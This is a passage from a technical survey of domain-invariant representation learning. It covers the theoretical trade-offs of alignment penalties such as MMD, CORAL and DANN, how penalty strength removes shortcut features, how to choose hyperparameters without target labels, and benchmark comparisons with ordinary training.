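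Zhao and colleagues applied this test to the Adult data, with sex as the attribute to hide. An ordinary network's features held 0.216 bits of information about income and 0.092 about sex, while an adversarially trained network's held 0.202 and 0.068. In theory, features with no information about sex could hold 0.628 bits about income, so by this test both networks are suboptimal. But the 0.628-bit limit assumes that the census data determine income exactly. That assumption seems wrong, since the ordinary network captures only 0.216 of the income label's roughly 0.8 bits of entropy. The gap therefore reflects how unpredictable income is, as well as any weakness in training.

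### Exact frontiers

For regression with squared loss, Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the frontier. Let ρ be the correlation between the quantity to predict and the attribute to hide, and let α be the share of the attribute's variance that the features can explain. For α between 0 and ρ², the features can explain at most this share of the variance in Y:

$$\Big(|\rho|\sqrt{\alpha}+\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-\alpha)}\Big)^2.$$

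With ρ = 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Share of the attribute's variance explained | Largest share of Y's variance explained |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 25% | 100% |

Explained variance falls most in the last steps towards perfect invariance. Reducing the leak from 25% to 5% lowers it by 9 points, and removing the last 5% lowers it by another 16. A designer who can tolerate a small leak may therefore avoid most of the loss.

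This analysis assumes that Y and the attribute are both linear functions of some kernel feature vector of the input. Encoders can reach the whole curve if that vector is Gaussian; otherwise the curve is only an upper limit. On a dataset of law students, with undergraduate grades as Y and sex as the attribute, all four methods tested were far from the curve. But a binary attribute cannot be a linear function of Gaussian features, so any method may be unable to reach the curve on this dataset.

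Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, derive both a frontier and the encoders that reach it, for labels and attributes of any type. They build the encoder from kernel functions and measure how strongly its features depend on the attribute by

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z,A)=\sum_j\sum_\beta \mathrm{Cov}\big(Z_j,\beta(A)\big)^2,$$

where Z_j is one feature and β runs over a basis of functions of the attribute. The encoder maximises

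$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,Y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,A),\qquad 0\le\lambda<1,$$

with a constraint that keeps the features roughly uncorrelated and their variances close to 1. The constraint also stops the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking its features.

The solution comes from an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no adversary and cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Each eigenvector gives one candidate feature, and its eigenvalue is that feature's contribution to the objective. The best encoder keeps the features whose eigenvalues are not negative. Solving the problem for different values of λ traces the frontier.

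The frontier is exact for this objective, but Dep detects every kind of dependence only if the features and the functions of the attribute are jointly close to normal. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this is often roughly true when a few features summarise high-dimensional data. Otherwise, Dep detects only differences in the features' means. With two domains, it is always proportional to the squared distance between the mean feature vectors, which DDC also penalises. Features can then have zero Dep without being invariant, in which case the frontier understates how much accuracy is lost by making them invariant.

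Sadeghi and colleagues tested their encoders on predicting employment from US census data while hiding age, and on predicting high cheekbones from celebrity photos while hiding age and gender. They found that their encoders generally gave better trade-offs than adversarial training, whose results varied widely between runs on the census data. On the photos, an earlier kernel method did equally well. Dep also rose and fell with separate measures of invariance, which suggests that it was a reasonable guide to invariance on these data. The results imply that some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from poor optimisation rather than from the invariance requirement itself.

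They also removed age from the encoder's input on the census data, which made the trade-off slightly worse. An encoder that receives an attribute as input can correct for its influence on the other inputs, just as the three-group encoder needs the hospital as input to remove information about it from the representation.

### When invariance costs nothing

If the input determines the label and the label is independent of the domain, perfect invariance requires no loss of accuracy. The encoder can output the label itself, which has the same distribution in every domain.

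Real inputs rarely determine the label fully, and in that case invariance can reduce accuracy even when class rates are equal. Suppose half the scans in each of two hospitals, the source and the target, show pneumonia, and source scans always determine the diagnosis. In the target, 20% of scans show pneumonia clearly, and the other 80% look alike, with pneumonia in 37.5% of them. The best rule for the target predicts pneumonia only for the clear cases and is wrong on 30% of scans. The best rule for the source predicts pneumonia for 50% of scans, but a classifier that uses invariant features must predict it at the same rate in both hospitals. The lowest combined error comes from predicting pneumonia for 50% of scans in each, which raises the target error to 37.5%.

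Enough of the predictive information must therefore carry no information about the domain. Perfect invariance leaves the lowest achievable joint error unchanged exactly when some classifier with that error predicts each class at the same rate in both domains. The features can then be that classifier's predictions. If the head must also give accurate probabilities, the condition is stricter, because the distribution of predicted probabilities must also match across domains.

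The class-rate bound does not apply to conditional invariance. An encoder that outputs the label is conditionally invariant whatever the class proportions are, so when the input determines the label, matching features within each class need not reduce accuracy.

### Several training domains

With more than two domains, the class-rate argument still applies to every pair. Suppose three training hospitals have pneumonia rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. If their features all match, any head predicts pneumonia at the same rate in all three. The average error across the hospitals is then at least 20%, with the minimum reached when the predicted rate is 50%.

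In *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, Phung, Le and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invariance. General invariance requires features that let a single head do well on all the training domains. If the target is available, the pooled training features must also match the target's. Compressed invariance also requires the training domains' features to match one another. In domain generalisation, where the target is unavailable, general invariance amounts to ERM.

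If the three hospitals in the example supply equal amounts of data and the target's pneumonia rate is 50%, the pooled rate is also 50%. An encoder that outputs the diagnosis then satisfies general invariance and makes no errors, whereas compressed invariance forces an average error rate of at least 20%.

Phung and colleagues prove a trade-off similar to the Jensen-Shannon bound:

$$d(Y_P,Y_T)\;\le\;\sqrt{R_P}+d(Z_P,Z_T)+\sqrt{R_T}.$$

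Here P is the pool of training domains and R is the average loss. Both d and R are based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. If the pool and the target have different class proportions, the features and the two losses cannot all be close to ideal. A second version, for compressed invariance, adds the distances between training domains. But both versions compare only the pool's class proportions with the target's, so they don't capture the 20% drop in accuracy in the example.

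Phung and colleagues tested a DANN-style penalty on coloured digits, using training domains in which the colour agreed with the label between 60% and 100% of the time. On a target with 70% agreement, a moderate penalty improved accuracy, but too strong a penalty reduced it. On a target with 5% agreement, using no penalty was best, but accuracy was below 50% in every case, which is worse than guessing between the two classes, so that result mainly shows which setting failed least. Differences in class proportions probably do not explain these losses, because the experiment varied only the link between colour and label.

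Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, ask whether alignment conflicts with data augmentation, which makes the training domains more varied. They divide features into three groups:

- invariant features, which have the same distribution in every domain, including possible targets;
- spurious invariant features, which have the same distribution in all the training domains but not in some target;
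- variant features, which differ between training domains.

For example, if every training domain has only black cats and white dogs, colour is a spurious invariant feature. An alignment penalty does nothing to remove it, and the classification head will fail on white cats. Augmentation that changes the animals' colours in some training domains makes colour a variant feature, which alignment can remove.

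Their upper bound on target error has separate terms for variant features and for spurious invariant features. In theory, perfect alignment removes the variant terms. Augmentation never increases the spurious term, and reduces it only if it changes which features are spurious. Alignment and augmentation are compatible because they act on different parts of the bound. However, careless augmentation can increase the differences between training domains.

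This result assumes that invariant features determine the label in every domain. If the labelling rule is also the same in every domain, the class proportions must be equal and the class-rate bound is zero. The theory therefore shows that alignment and augmentation can work together when invariance need not reduce accuracy, but it does not remove the loss of accuracy when class proportions differ.

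The experiments used MixStyle, which creates new styles by mixing feature statistics from different domains. The table gives average target accuracy (%) for increasing numbers of training domains, including the created domains.

| Benchmark | 3 domains | 4 domains | 6 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG (four digit datasets) | 62.3 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| PACS | 75.1 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Office-Home | 61.9 | 62.0 | 62.8 |

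Wang and colleagues then combined MixStyle with a Wasserstein penalty. On most targets, the gap between target error and training error was smaller with both than with either alone. This is weak evidence of better predictions, because a penalty can also shrink the gap by raising the training error. With PACS photos as the target, the penalty raised the training error and widened the gap, so the target error rose even more than the training error. The team suggests that alignment removed information needed to recognise the classes.

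## What happens as the penalty is strengthened

Strengthening an alignment penalty removes some features from a network sooner than others. The penalty helps if the features that fail in the target domain disappear while useful ones remain. Wang and colleagues, in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, calculate when this happens in a very small model. Their method comes from the physics of phase transitions, which describes, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms.

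### A model with two weights

The model has one input feature X, an encoder weight w and a head weight θ, and it predicts wθX. The product β = wθ measures how strongly the model uses the feature. Apart from a constant, training minimises

$$-a\,w\theta+\frac{m}{2}w^2\theta^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\big(w^2+\theta^2\big)+\frac{\lambda_2\gamma}{2}w^2+\frac{\lambda_4\gamma}{2}w^2\theta^2.$$

The first two terms are the squared task loss, where a = E[XY] is the feature's signal and m = E[X²]. The third is weight decay. The last two are penalties with strengths λ₂ and λ₄. The feature's sensitivity, γ, measures how much it varies between domains.

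Many pairs of weights give the same β. For the cheapest pair, the terms in w² and θ² add up to √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))·|β|, so training in effect minimises

$$-a\beta+\frac{m+\lambda_4\gamma}{2}\beta^2+\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\;|\beta|.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for how strongly the trained model uses the feature:

$$|\beta^*|=\frac{\big[\,|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\,\big]_+}{m+\lambda_4\gamma},$$

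where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The two penalties act differently because λ₂ increases the |β| term and λ₄ increases the β² term. The slope of |β| is the same however small β is, so a large enough λ₂ brings β all the way to zero. This happens at

$$\lambda_2=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

The slope of β² shrinks along with β, so λ₄ reduces the use of a feature but never eliminates it.

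Elimination also depends on weight decay. If μ is zero, β stays at a/m for every λ₂, because the encoder can avoid the penalty by shrinking w, as it can with CORAL and MMD in larger networks.

### A shortcut and a stable feature

Let μ = 0.1, m = 1 and λ₄ = 0, and suppose the input has two uncorrelated features. One is a shortcut with signal 0.8 and sensitivity 1, and the other is a stable feature with signal 0.6 and sensitivity 0.05. In the target, the shortcut's signal reverses to −0.8. The table gives mean squared errors, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

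| λ₂ | Use of the shortcut | Use of the stable feature | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1.32 |
| 6.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shortcut vanishes at λ₂ = 6.3, and the stable feature survives until λ₂ = 70. Wang and colleagues call such a range a selective-retention window. The target error is lowest at the bottom of the window, because increasing λ₂ further only weakens the stable feature. The source error rises throughout, so it can't be used to find where the target error is lowest.

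With λ₄ instead of λ₂, the lowest target error is about 0.81, near λ₄ = 14. At that point the model still uses the shortcut slightly (0.05), and its use of the stable feature has fallen to 0.29.

A useful feature can also disappear before the shortcut does. If another stable feature had a signal of only 0.2 and the same sensitivity of 0.05, it would vanish at λ₂ = 6. A shortcut that looks the same in every training domain has zero sensitivity, so it would survive at any penalty strength.

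### Which kind of penalty each method applies

The encoder outputs wX, so the difference between two domains' mean features is proportional to w, and its square to w². Linear MMD is therefore a λ₂ penalty, and its effect on a feature depends on how far that feature's mean shifts between domains. If class proportions differ between domains, the mean of any feature that tracks the label will usually shift too, so the penalty weakens features the task needs, consistent with the lower bound on joint error.

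Covariances are proportional to w², so the covariance-only CORAL loss is proportional to w⁴. Like the λ₄ term, though not identical to it, this loss flattens out near zero, so it shrinks features gradually. CORAL that also compares means contains both kinds of penalty, and in this model it eliminates a feature at the same penalty strength as the mean term alone would. Gaussian MMD behaves like linear MMD near zero if the means differ, but its higher-order terms change the path at larger values of w.

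To analyse DANN, Wang and colleagues replace the discriminator with a linear regression that predicts the domain and has its own weight decay, μ_D. With the best such discriminator, the encoder's penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda c^2w^2}{2(\mu_D+m\,w^2)},$$

where c measures how well the feature predicts the domain. The penalty grows like w² at first and then levels off, so it puts little pressure on a feature that the network already uses heavily.

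As a result, the starting weights can decide the outcome. In the shortcut example with μ_D = 0.001 and λc² = 0.1, a network that starts with w close to zero never learns the shortcut, while a network that already uses it keeps using it at about 0.70, as if there were no penalty. This may be one reason DANN's results vary between random seeds. Real discriminators train alongside the encoder and can cycle, which this simplified version leaves out.

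### Tests with constructed features

Wang and colleagues first tested the predicted strengths at which features vanish. They trained one-feature models over a range of penalty strengths and extrapolated to the strength at which β would reach zero. These estimates closely matched the predictions for linear MMD and for CORAL with means, but they had to exclude 24 of 52 settings because the model clearly used the feature at too few strengths.

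The next experiment used four training domains with one stable feature, one shortcut and four features of pure noise. In the test domains, the shortcut's relation to the label was reversed. Linear MMD and the version of CORAL that also matches means eliminated the shortcut at a finite penalty strength, while covariance-only CORAL reduced it gradually. DANN's paths were unstable and differed between seeds.

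The model kept the stable feature under stronger penalties when it had more data. The feature's true mean was the same in every domain, but the penalty acts on sample means, which differed slightly by chance. Its average measured sensitivity fell from 0.029 with 256 examples per domain to 0.0005 with 8,192. The shortcut's sensitivity was above 5 in both cases.

According to the formula, with a weight decay of 0.2 and a signal of 0.6, the stable feature should vanish at a λ of about 56 with the smaller samples and about 3,000 with the larger ones. The shortcut should be gone by a λ of about 0.6 in either case. In the experiment, the stable feature did weaken earlier with 256 examples. Every update used all the training data, so the weakening came from the size of the dataset, not from the extra noise of small batches.

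The penalties differed in the same ways in ReLU networks with one, two or three hidden layers. But the values of λ at which the shortcut disappeared changed with the architecture, so a λ chosen for one network cannot be carried over to another.

In another experiment, two features each shifted between domains, but the shifts cancelled in their sum, which predicted the label. Penalties that treated the features separately removed this stable sum along with the shortcut. A penalty based on the full matrix of sensitivities, which includes how the features shift together, removed the shortcut but kept the sum.

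Training also slows down near the penalty strength at which a feature vanishes. In the shortcut example, at a learning rate of 0.03, removing 90% of a small remaining trace takes about 7,900 steps at λ₂ = 7 and 2,100 at λ₂ = 10. Wang and colleagues measured recovery times in a similar two-weight model and found them within 0.6% of the theoretical values. A trace of a shortcut may therefore remain at the end of training because training stopped too early rather than because the penalty was too weak.

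### Digits with a marker in the corner

The most realistic test used MNIST, and the task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so even a perfect digit classifier would have an AUC of only 0.75. The shortcut was a bright marker in the corner of the image, which alone had an average AUC of 0.85 in the four training domains and 0.15 in the test domains.

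In one version, all four domains contained the same digit images and differed only in their markers. Without a penalty, the network's test AUC was 0.215. With linear MMD at λ = 10⁶, it was 0.734, and the network's response to the marker fell to 1% of its original level. This network's AUC for the true, unflipped digit classes was 0.981, slightly above the 0.977 of the network without a penalty. CORAL with means did about as well. At higher strengths, the networks lost information about the digits or collapsed. With covariance-only CORAL, the network still responded substantially to the marker over much of the range of penalty strengths.

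In the other version, each domain had different images, and only a quarter as many. Although Wang and colleagues matched the domains closely, with equal numbers of each digit and nearly equal average images, the window largely disappeared. As the response to the marker fell, digit recognition got worse. Results for linear MMD and CORAL with means varied widely between seeds, and some runs recognised digits poorly. Neither DANN nor covariance-only CORAL consistently removed the marker while keeping the digits.

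This second version is closer to practice, because two hospitals never scan the same patients under identical conditions. It also changed both the images and the amount of data, so it does not show which change closed the window.

These experiments are small, using networks with at most three hidden layers, and the designers chose which feature was the shortcut. The penalties that worked most reliably in the synthetic tests used the true sensitivities, which the researchers knew because they had built the data. Wang and colleagues note that a limited number of training domains is not enough to determine these sensitivities without further assumptions. The theory is better evidence about how the solution changes as the penalty is strengthened than about how strong the penalty should be for a real network.

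### Earlier signs of too much alignment

Older experiments on standard datasets showed similar curves. Long and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 2 for DAN, their MMD method, on two tasks with webcam images as the target, and accuracy rose and then fell on both. The small model produces the same shape, but these experiments do not confirm the model's explanation because they did not measure which features the network lost.

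Target accuracy can also rise and then fall during a single training run. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the decline to differences in class proportions, which, by their lower bound, must reduce accuracy once the features match. They saw similar declines with more powerful networks on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced.

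The decline fits the theory but could have other causes. An encoder that gradually matches the wrong digits would produce the same curve, even with equal class proportions. Whatever the cause, stopping training when source accuracy peaks would be too late.

### How classes lose their separation

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, used singular value decomposition to study how adversarial training changes the features. This method splits a table of feature vectors into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value showing how much the features vary along it. Adversarial training made the features transfer better but separate the classes less well. The directions with the largest singular values dominated the transfer, while training too heavily suppressed other directions that held much of the information about the classes.

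The two-weight model suggests why weak directions might suffer most. Scaling a feature down by a factor s reduces its signal by s and its sensitivity by s². The strength at which it vanishes is then

$$\frac{a^2}{\mu\gamma}-\frac{\mu}{s^2\gamma},$$

which falls as s gets smaller. At full scale, the stable feature in the example vanishes at λ₂ = 70, but at a quarter of its scale it vanishes at 40. The comparison is loose, because the model has no trained discriminator and its features do not interact.

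Chen and colleagues respond with batch spectral penalisation, which adds a penalty on the largest singular values in each batch. This strengthens the other directions relative to the dominant ones. They report significantly higher accuracy than the adversarial methods they built on.

*Dynamic Weighted Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) measures alignment by MMD, and class separation by the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them. It finds that the two can get out of balance in DANN, leaving the features excessively aligned or excessively separated. Its method uses these measurements to adjust the weights of the two objectives during training, so λ is not fixed in advance.

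The spread within a class can grow simply because the domains move together. For a class with equal numbers of examples in both domains,

$$\text{pooled variance}=\text{average variance within a domain}+\tfrac14(\text{difference in means})^2.$$

If normalisation keeps the pooled variance at 1 and the domain means differ by 1, the variance within each domain is 0.75 on average. It rises to 1 once the means match. This increase does no harm if the distance between classes grows in proportion, so the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them is a better warning sign than the spread within classes alone.

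Aligning domains need not conflict with separating classes. In *Geometric Understanding of Discriminability and Transferability for Visual Domain Adaptation*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2024) represent each class in each domain by the subspace that its features span. The domains are perfectly aligned when each class spans the same subspace in both, and the classes are perfectly separated when their subspaces are perpendicular. Both conditions hold if, in both domains, cats vary only along one axis and dogs only along a perpendicular one.

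The team proves that an encoder can achieve both at once and derives a range of weights for balancing them. But they define alignment within each class, so the result doesn't remove the accuracy loss from matching overall distributions when class proportions differ. Their theory also uses the target's true labels, which the practical method must replace with predicted ones.

### Putting a limit on lost accuracy

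Instead of choosing λ, a designer can set the highest task loss they will accept and minimise the penalty within that limit:

$$\min_{g,h}\;D\big(g(X_S),g(X_T)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_y(g,h)\le c.$$

One way to limit the drop in source accuracy is to raise the penalty weight λ when the source loss is below a chosen limit c and lower it when the loss is above c. Training then stops aligning the features when further alignment would reduce source accuracy too much.

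This changes the target for the discriminator's accuracy when class proportions differ. With the pneumonia rates of 50% and 90% from the class-rate bound, a head can be perfect only if the best discriminator is right at least 70% of the time. If the head must stay perfect, the goal is therefore to reduce the best discriminator's accuracy to 70%, rather than to the 50% that full invariance would give.

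A limit on source loss protects every feature that predicts source labels, including shortcuts. In the table above, keeping the source error at or below 0.1 limits λ₂ to about 0.76. At that value, the model still uses the shortcut heavily, and its target error is 1.7. Target error is lowest when source error is 0.68, which few designers would accept without evidence that the source accuracy came from a shortcut.

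### Choosing λ without target labels

The penalty's scale depends on the method, the number of features and how the code averages over them. DAN's accuracy peaked at a λ between 0.1 and 2, while linear MMD needed a λ of 10⁶ in the MNIST experiment. A search over λ should therefore cover several orders of magnitude.

Choosing λ by source accuracy alone fails in the two-feature example, where it selects zero. Long and colleagues instead compared values of λ on a validation set of labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They looked for a low test error from the source classifier and a high test error from a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. They do not say how to weight the two errors, so a designer has to decide, for example, whether to accept two more points of source error for ten more points of domain-classifier error.

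These two errors also don't show whether the features match source classes to the wrong target classes, as in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample. Ganin and colleagues' reverse validation, which trains a second classifier on the predicted target labels and tests it on the source, can fail in the same way. If the second classifier uses the same features, it learns from the wrong target labels the same rule that holds on the source, so it scores perfectly there.

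With several labelled training domains, one can hold out a domain, train on the others and choose the λ that gives the best accuracy on it. This tests transfer directly, but the result depends on how much the held-out domain differs from the training domains. Suppose the shortcut's signal is 0.4 in the held-out domain, 0.8 in the training domains and −0.8 in the target. The best λ₂ on the held-out domain is then about 1.4, which leaves the target error at about 1.5, more than twice its minimum.

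One can estimate a rough upper limit on λ without target data by splitting a single labelled domain at random into two halves and applying the penalty between them. Both halves come from the same distribution, so the penalty has no real difference to remove, and any loss of accuracy comes from sampling noise or from the penalty shrinking the features. A value of λ that clearly lowers accuracy in this test is probably too high for real domains of about the same size.

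## Do the penalties beat ordinary training? Evidence from benchmarks

Published results vary widely on whether alignment penalties beat ERM. DANN scored 34 points above ERM in one study of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, but almost 12 points below it in Napoli and White's tests on whale recordings. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the benchmarks, which contain different kinds of shift. The rest comes from how researchers chose λ and the other settings, how many settings they tried, and whether the penalty could use unlabelled target data.

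### How the protocol affects the result

Accuracy varies by chance between training runs, so the best of many runs overstates a method's accuracy. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and a researcher tries 20 settings for a penalty and one for ERM, then reports the best test score of each. The penalty will appear to improve accuracy by about 3.7 points even if it has no effect.

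Researchers have often used target labels in this way. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) notes that several adaptation methods chose their settings by target performance, and calls model selection an unresolved issue in the field. The problem also affects later comparisons. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, chose its own models without target labels in some experiments but compared them with the best target accuracies of rival methods. A score chosen with target labels shows that a good setting exists, but people without those labels may be unable to find it.

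In unsupervised domain adaptation, the penalty uses unlabelled target examples that ERM does not use, so a gain over ERM reflects both the penalty and the extra data. In domain generalisation, neither method uses target data.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz designed DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. They argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In 2020 they compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, trying 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

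They chose among the 20 settings in three ways:

- **Source validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them.
- **Target validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. To limit this advantage, the researchers checked each setting only once, at the end of training. They do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

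The table gives average accuracy on the test domains, in per cent.

| Selection rule | ERM | DANN | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Target validation | 68.9 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.1 |

No penalty beats ERM by as much as one point under any model-selection rule. The choice of rule affects accuracy more, especially on Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. ERM scores 52.0% there with source validation, 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out and 58.5% with target validation.

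Colored MNIST also accounts for all of MMD's lead. On the other six datasets, MMD averages slightly below ERM under every rule, and DANN averages 0.6 to about 2 points below it. CORAL averages higher than ERM under every rule, but only by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

Some differences on individual datasets are more consistent. On Office-Home, CORAL beats ERM by 1.1 to 1.5 points under all three rules, while DANN trails ERM by 1.5 to 2.1. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, DANN beats ERM by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

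DomainBed's ERM was also unusually strong. It scored 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with previous best published results of 84.5% and 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, including random colour changes and conversion to greyscale. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, so their ERM was already partly invariant to colour. They add that earlier methods might improve with the same techniques. Still, some of the gains in earlier papers were probably over a weak baseline.

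CORAL did less well on WILDS, a collection of shifts taken from real applications. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, it scored below ERM, even in the extended version of the benchmark, which supplies unlabelled target images. But in Napoli and White's later tests on Camelyon17, CORAL beat ERM even with ordinary random batches. So the ranking of two methods can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even on a single dataset.

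### Shortcuts and missing classes

The penalties have done much better on benchmarks built around a shortcut. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* compared them with ERM in 2026, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and 20 random settings per method. In one of its benchmarks, Waterbirds, the model classifies birds as land birds or water birds, and the background usually matches the bird. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

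| Benchmark | ERM | DANN | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| Spawrious, an easy split | 91.0 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Spawrious, a hard split | 77.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.7 |

The gains of about 30 points are probably not all due to the penalties. ERM used random batches, while the penalty methods used batches with equal numbers of images from each domain. Balancing batches can weaken a shortcut on its own. Suppose bird and background match in 95% of 9,000 images from one domain and in 50% of 1,000 images from another. On average, they match in 90.5% of the images in a random batch and 72.5% of those in a balanced batch.

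The study did not test ERM with balanced batches, but it did test invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with them. IRM looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain, without requiring the features to match across domains. It scored 65.1% on Colored MNIST and 89.2% on Waterbirds, about as well as the alignment penalties. On DomainBed's Colored MNIST with source validation, ERM and the three penalties scored within 0.5 points of one another.

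Gains can also appear when some classes are missing from some training domains. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (Noguchi and Shirakawa, 2023) tested this with a ResNet-18 on versions of PACS and Office-Home in which each domain has its own set of classes. A third benchmark, Multi-Datasets, combines several image collections. The target domains also contain classes that appear in no training domain, which the network should label as unknown. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the known classes.

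| Benchmark | Test data | ERM | DANN | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain PACS | Training domains | 97.3 | – | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| | Unseen domain | 49.7 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| Open-domain Office-Home | Training domains | 83.9 | – | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| | Unseen domain | 53.2 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 57.3 |
| Multi-Datasets | Training domains | 93.3 | – | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| | Unseen domain | 45.1 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 46.6 |

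On PACS, CORAL lowers accuracy by 7 points on the training domains and raises it by 8.5 points on the unseen domain. The class-rate bound leads us to expect such a loss when class proportions differ. But the bound applies only to the domains whose features the penalty matches, so it does not rule out a gain on other domains.

A likely reason for the gain is that ERM uses style as a clue to the class. If guitars appear only among the sketches, for example, pencil lines become evidence for a guitar. Relying on style helps on the training domains but fails on guitars in a new style, and CORAL discourages it. The per-class results on Office-Home fit this explanation. CORAL and MMD did better than ERM on classes missing from one or two training domains, but worse on classes present in all three.

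Every method in this study used default settings, including a penalty weight of 1, so tuning could change the comparison. The drop in accuracy on the training domains can also be avoided. Noguchi and Shirakawa trained one CORAL network per training domain, gave that domain extra weight in the task loss, and averaged the networks' predictions. On PACS, this ensemble scored 97.5% on the training domains and 59.5% on the unseen one. However, it was worse at detecting unknown classes. Its H-score, which gives equal weight to classifying known classes and detecting unknown ones, was 43.2, compared with 52.8 for a single CORAL network.

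### Adaptation with unlabelled target data

DANN looks much better when it can use unlabelled data from the target domain. Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, compared methods on Modern Office-31, an updated version of Office-31. DANN raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.4 points and Deep CORAL by 0.4. These gains are based on the highest target accuracy reached, which assumes that target labels are available to choose the model.

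Deep CORAL's small gain does not contradict CORAL's slight lead on DomainBed, whose version also compares means.

The team also reran older methods on the original Office-31 and Office-Home. DANN scored 85.0% on Office-31 and 63.1% on Office-Home, which is 2.8 and 5.5 points above the published figures, and the new implementation alone accounts for these gains. DAN, the multi-layer MMD method, scored 83.9%, which is 3.5 points above the 80.4% that Long and colleagues reported for it with a ResNet. The team reports an 11-point improvement for DAN because it uses the published AlexNet result of 72.9% as the baseline.

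In 2021, Musgrave and colleagues tested adaptation algorithms together with rules for choosing a trained model. They found that the algorithms differed less in accuracy than earlier papers had suggested, and that these differences were small compared with the accuracy lost by choosing a model without target labels.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* that this study covered only three label-free rules. Theirs covers 13 rules and ten adaptation algorithms, including DANN and MMD but not CORAL. They trained over 80,000 models on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, across 11 source-target pairs. For each algorithm they tried three values of λ and saved 50 checkpoints per run.

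When checkpoints were selected using target labels, the algorithms' average accuracy exceeded that of source-only training in 10 of the 11 pairs. Without target labels, even the best selection rule for each pair yielded a model on average 6.4 points worse than the best one available. Identifying that rule also requires target labels, so the loss in practice would be larger.

The table gives results for one pair, where the task is to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from two phases of the same research project. The figures are percentages for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

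| How the checkpoint is chosen | Source only | MMD | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 88.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Source validation | 81.2 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| DEV-N | 80.9 | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| InfoMax | 84.2 | 82.4 | 87.3 |
| ClassAMI | 80.9 | 58.1 | 82.1 |

MMD beats source-only training under some model-selection rules and loses under others. With ClassAMI, which checks whether the predicted classes agree with clusters in the target features, the selected MMD model is 30 points worse than the best one. DANN is ahead under all eight label-free rules reported in the paper's main text, but its lead is often smaller than the variation between folds because each test fold contains only about 80 people.

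DEV-N is a variant of Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. DEV estimates target error from labelled source examples, giving more weight to those whose features are more common in the target than in the source. This works only if labels depend on the features in the same way in both domains. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, DEV would give every example a weight of 1 and estimate a target error of 0 for a head that is always wrong on the target.

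InfoMax uses no labels. It gives high scores to models whose target predictions are confident but spread across the classes, so a model that confidently swaps the two classes scores as well as one that gets them right.

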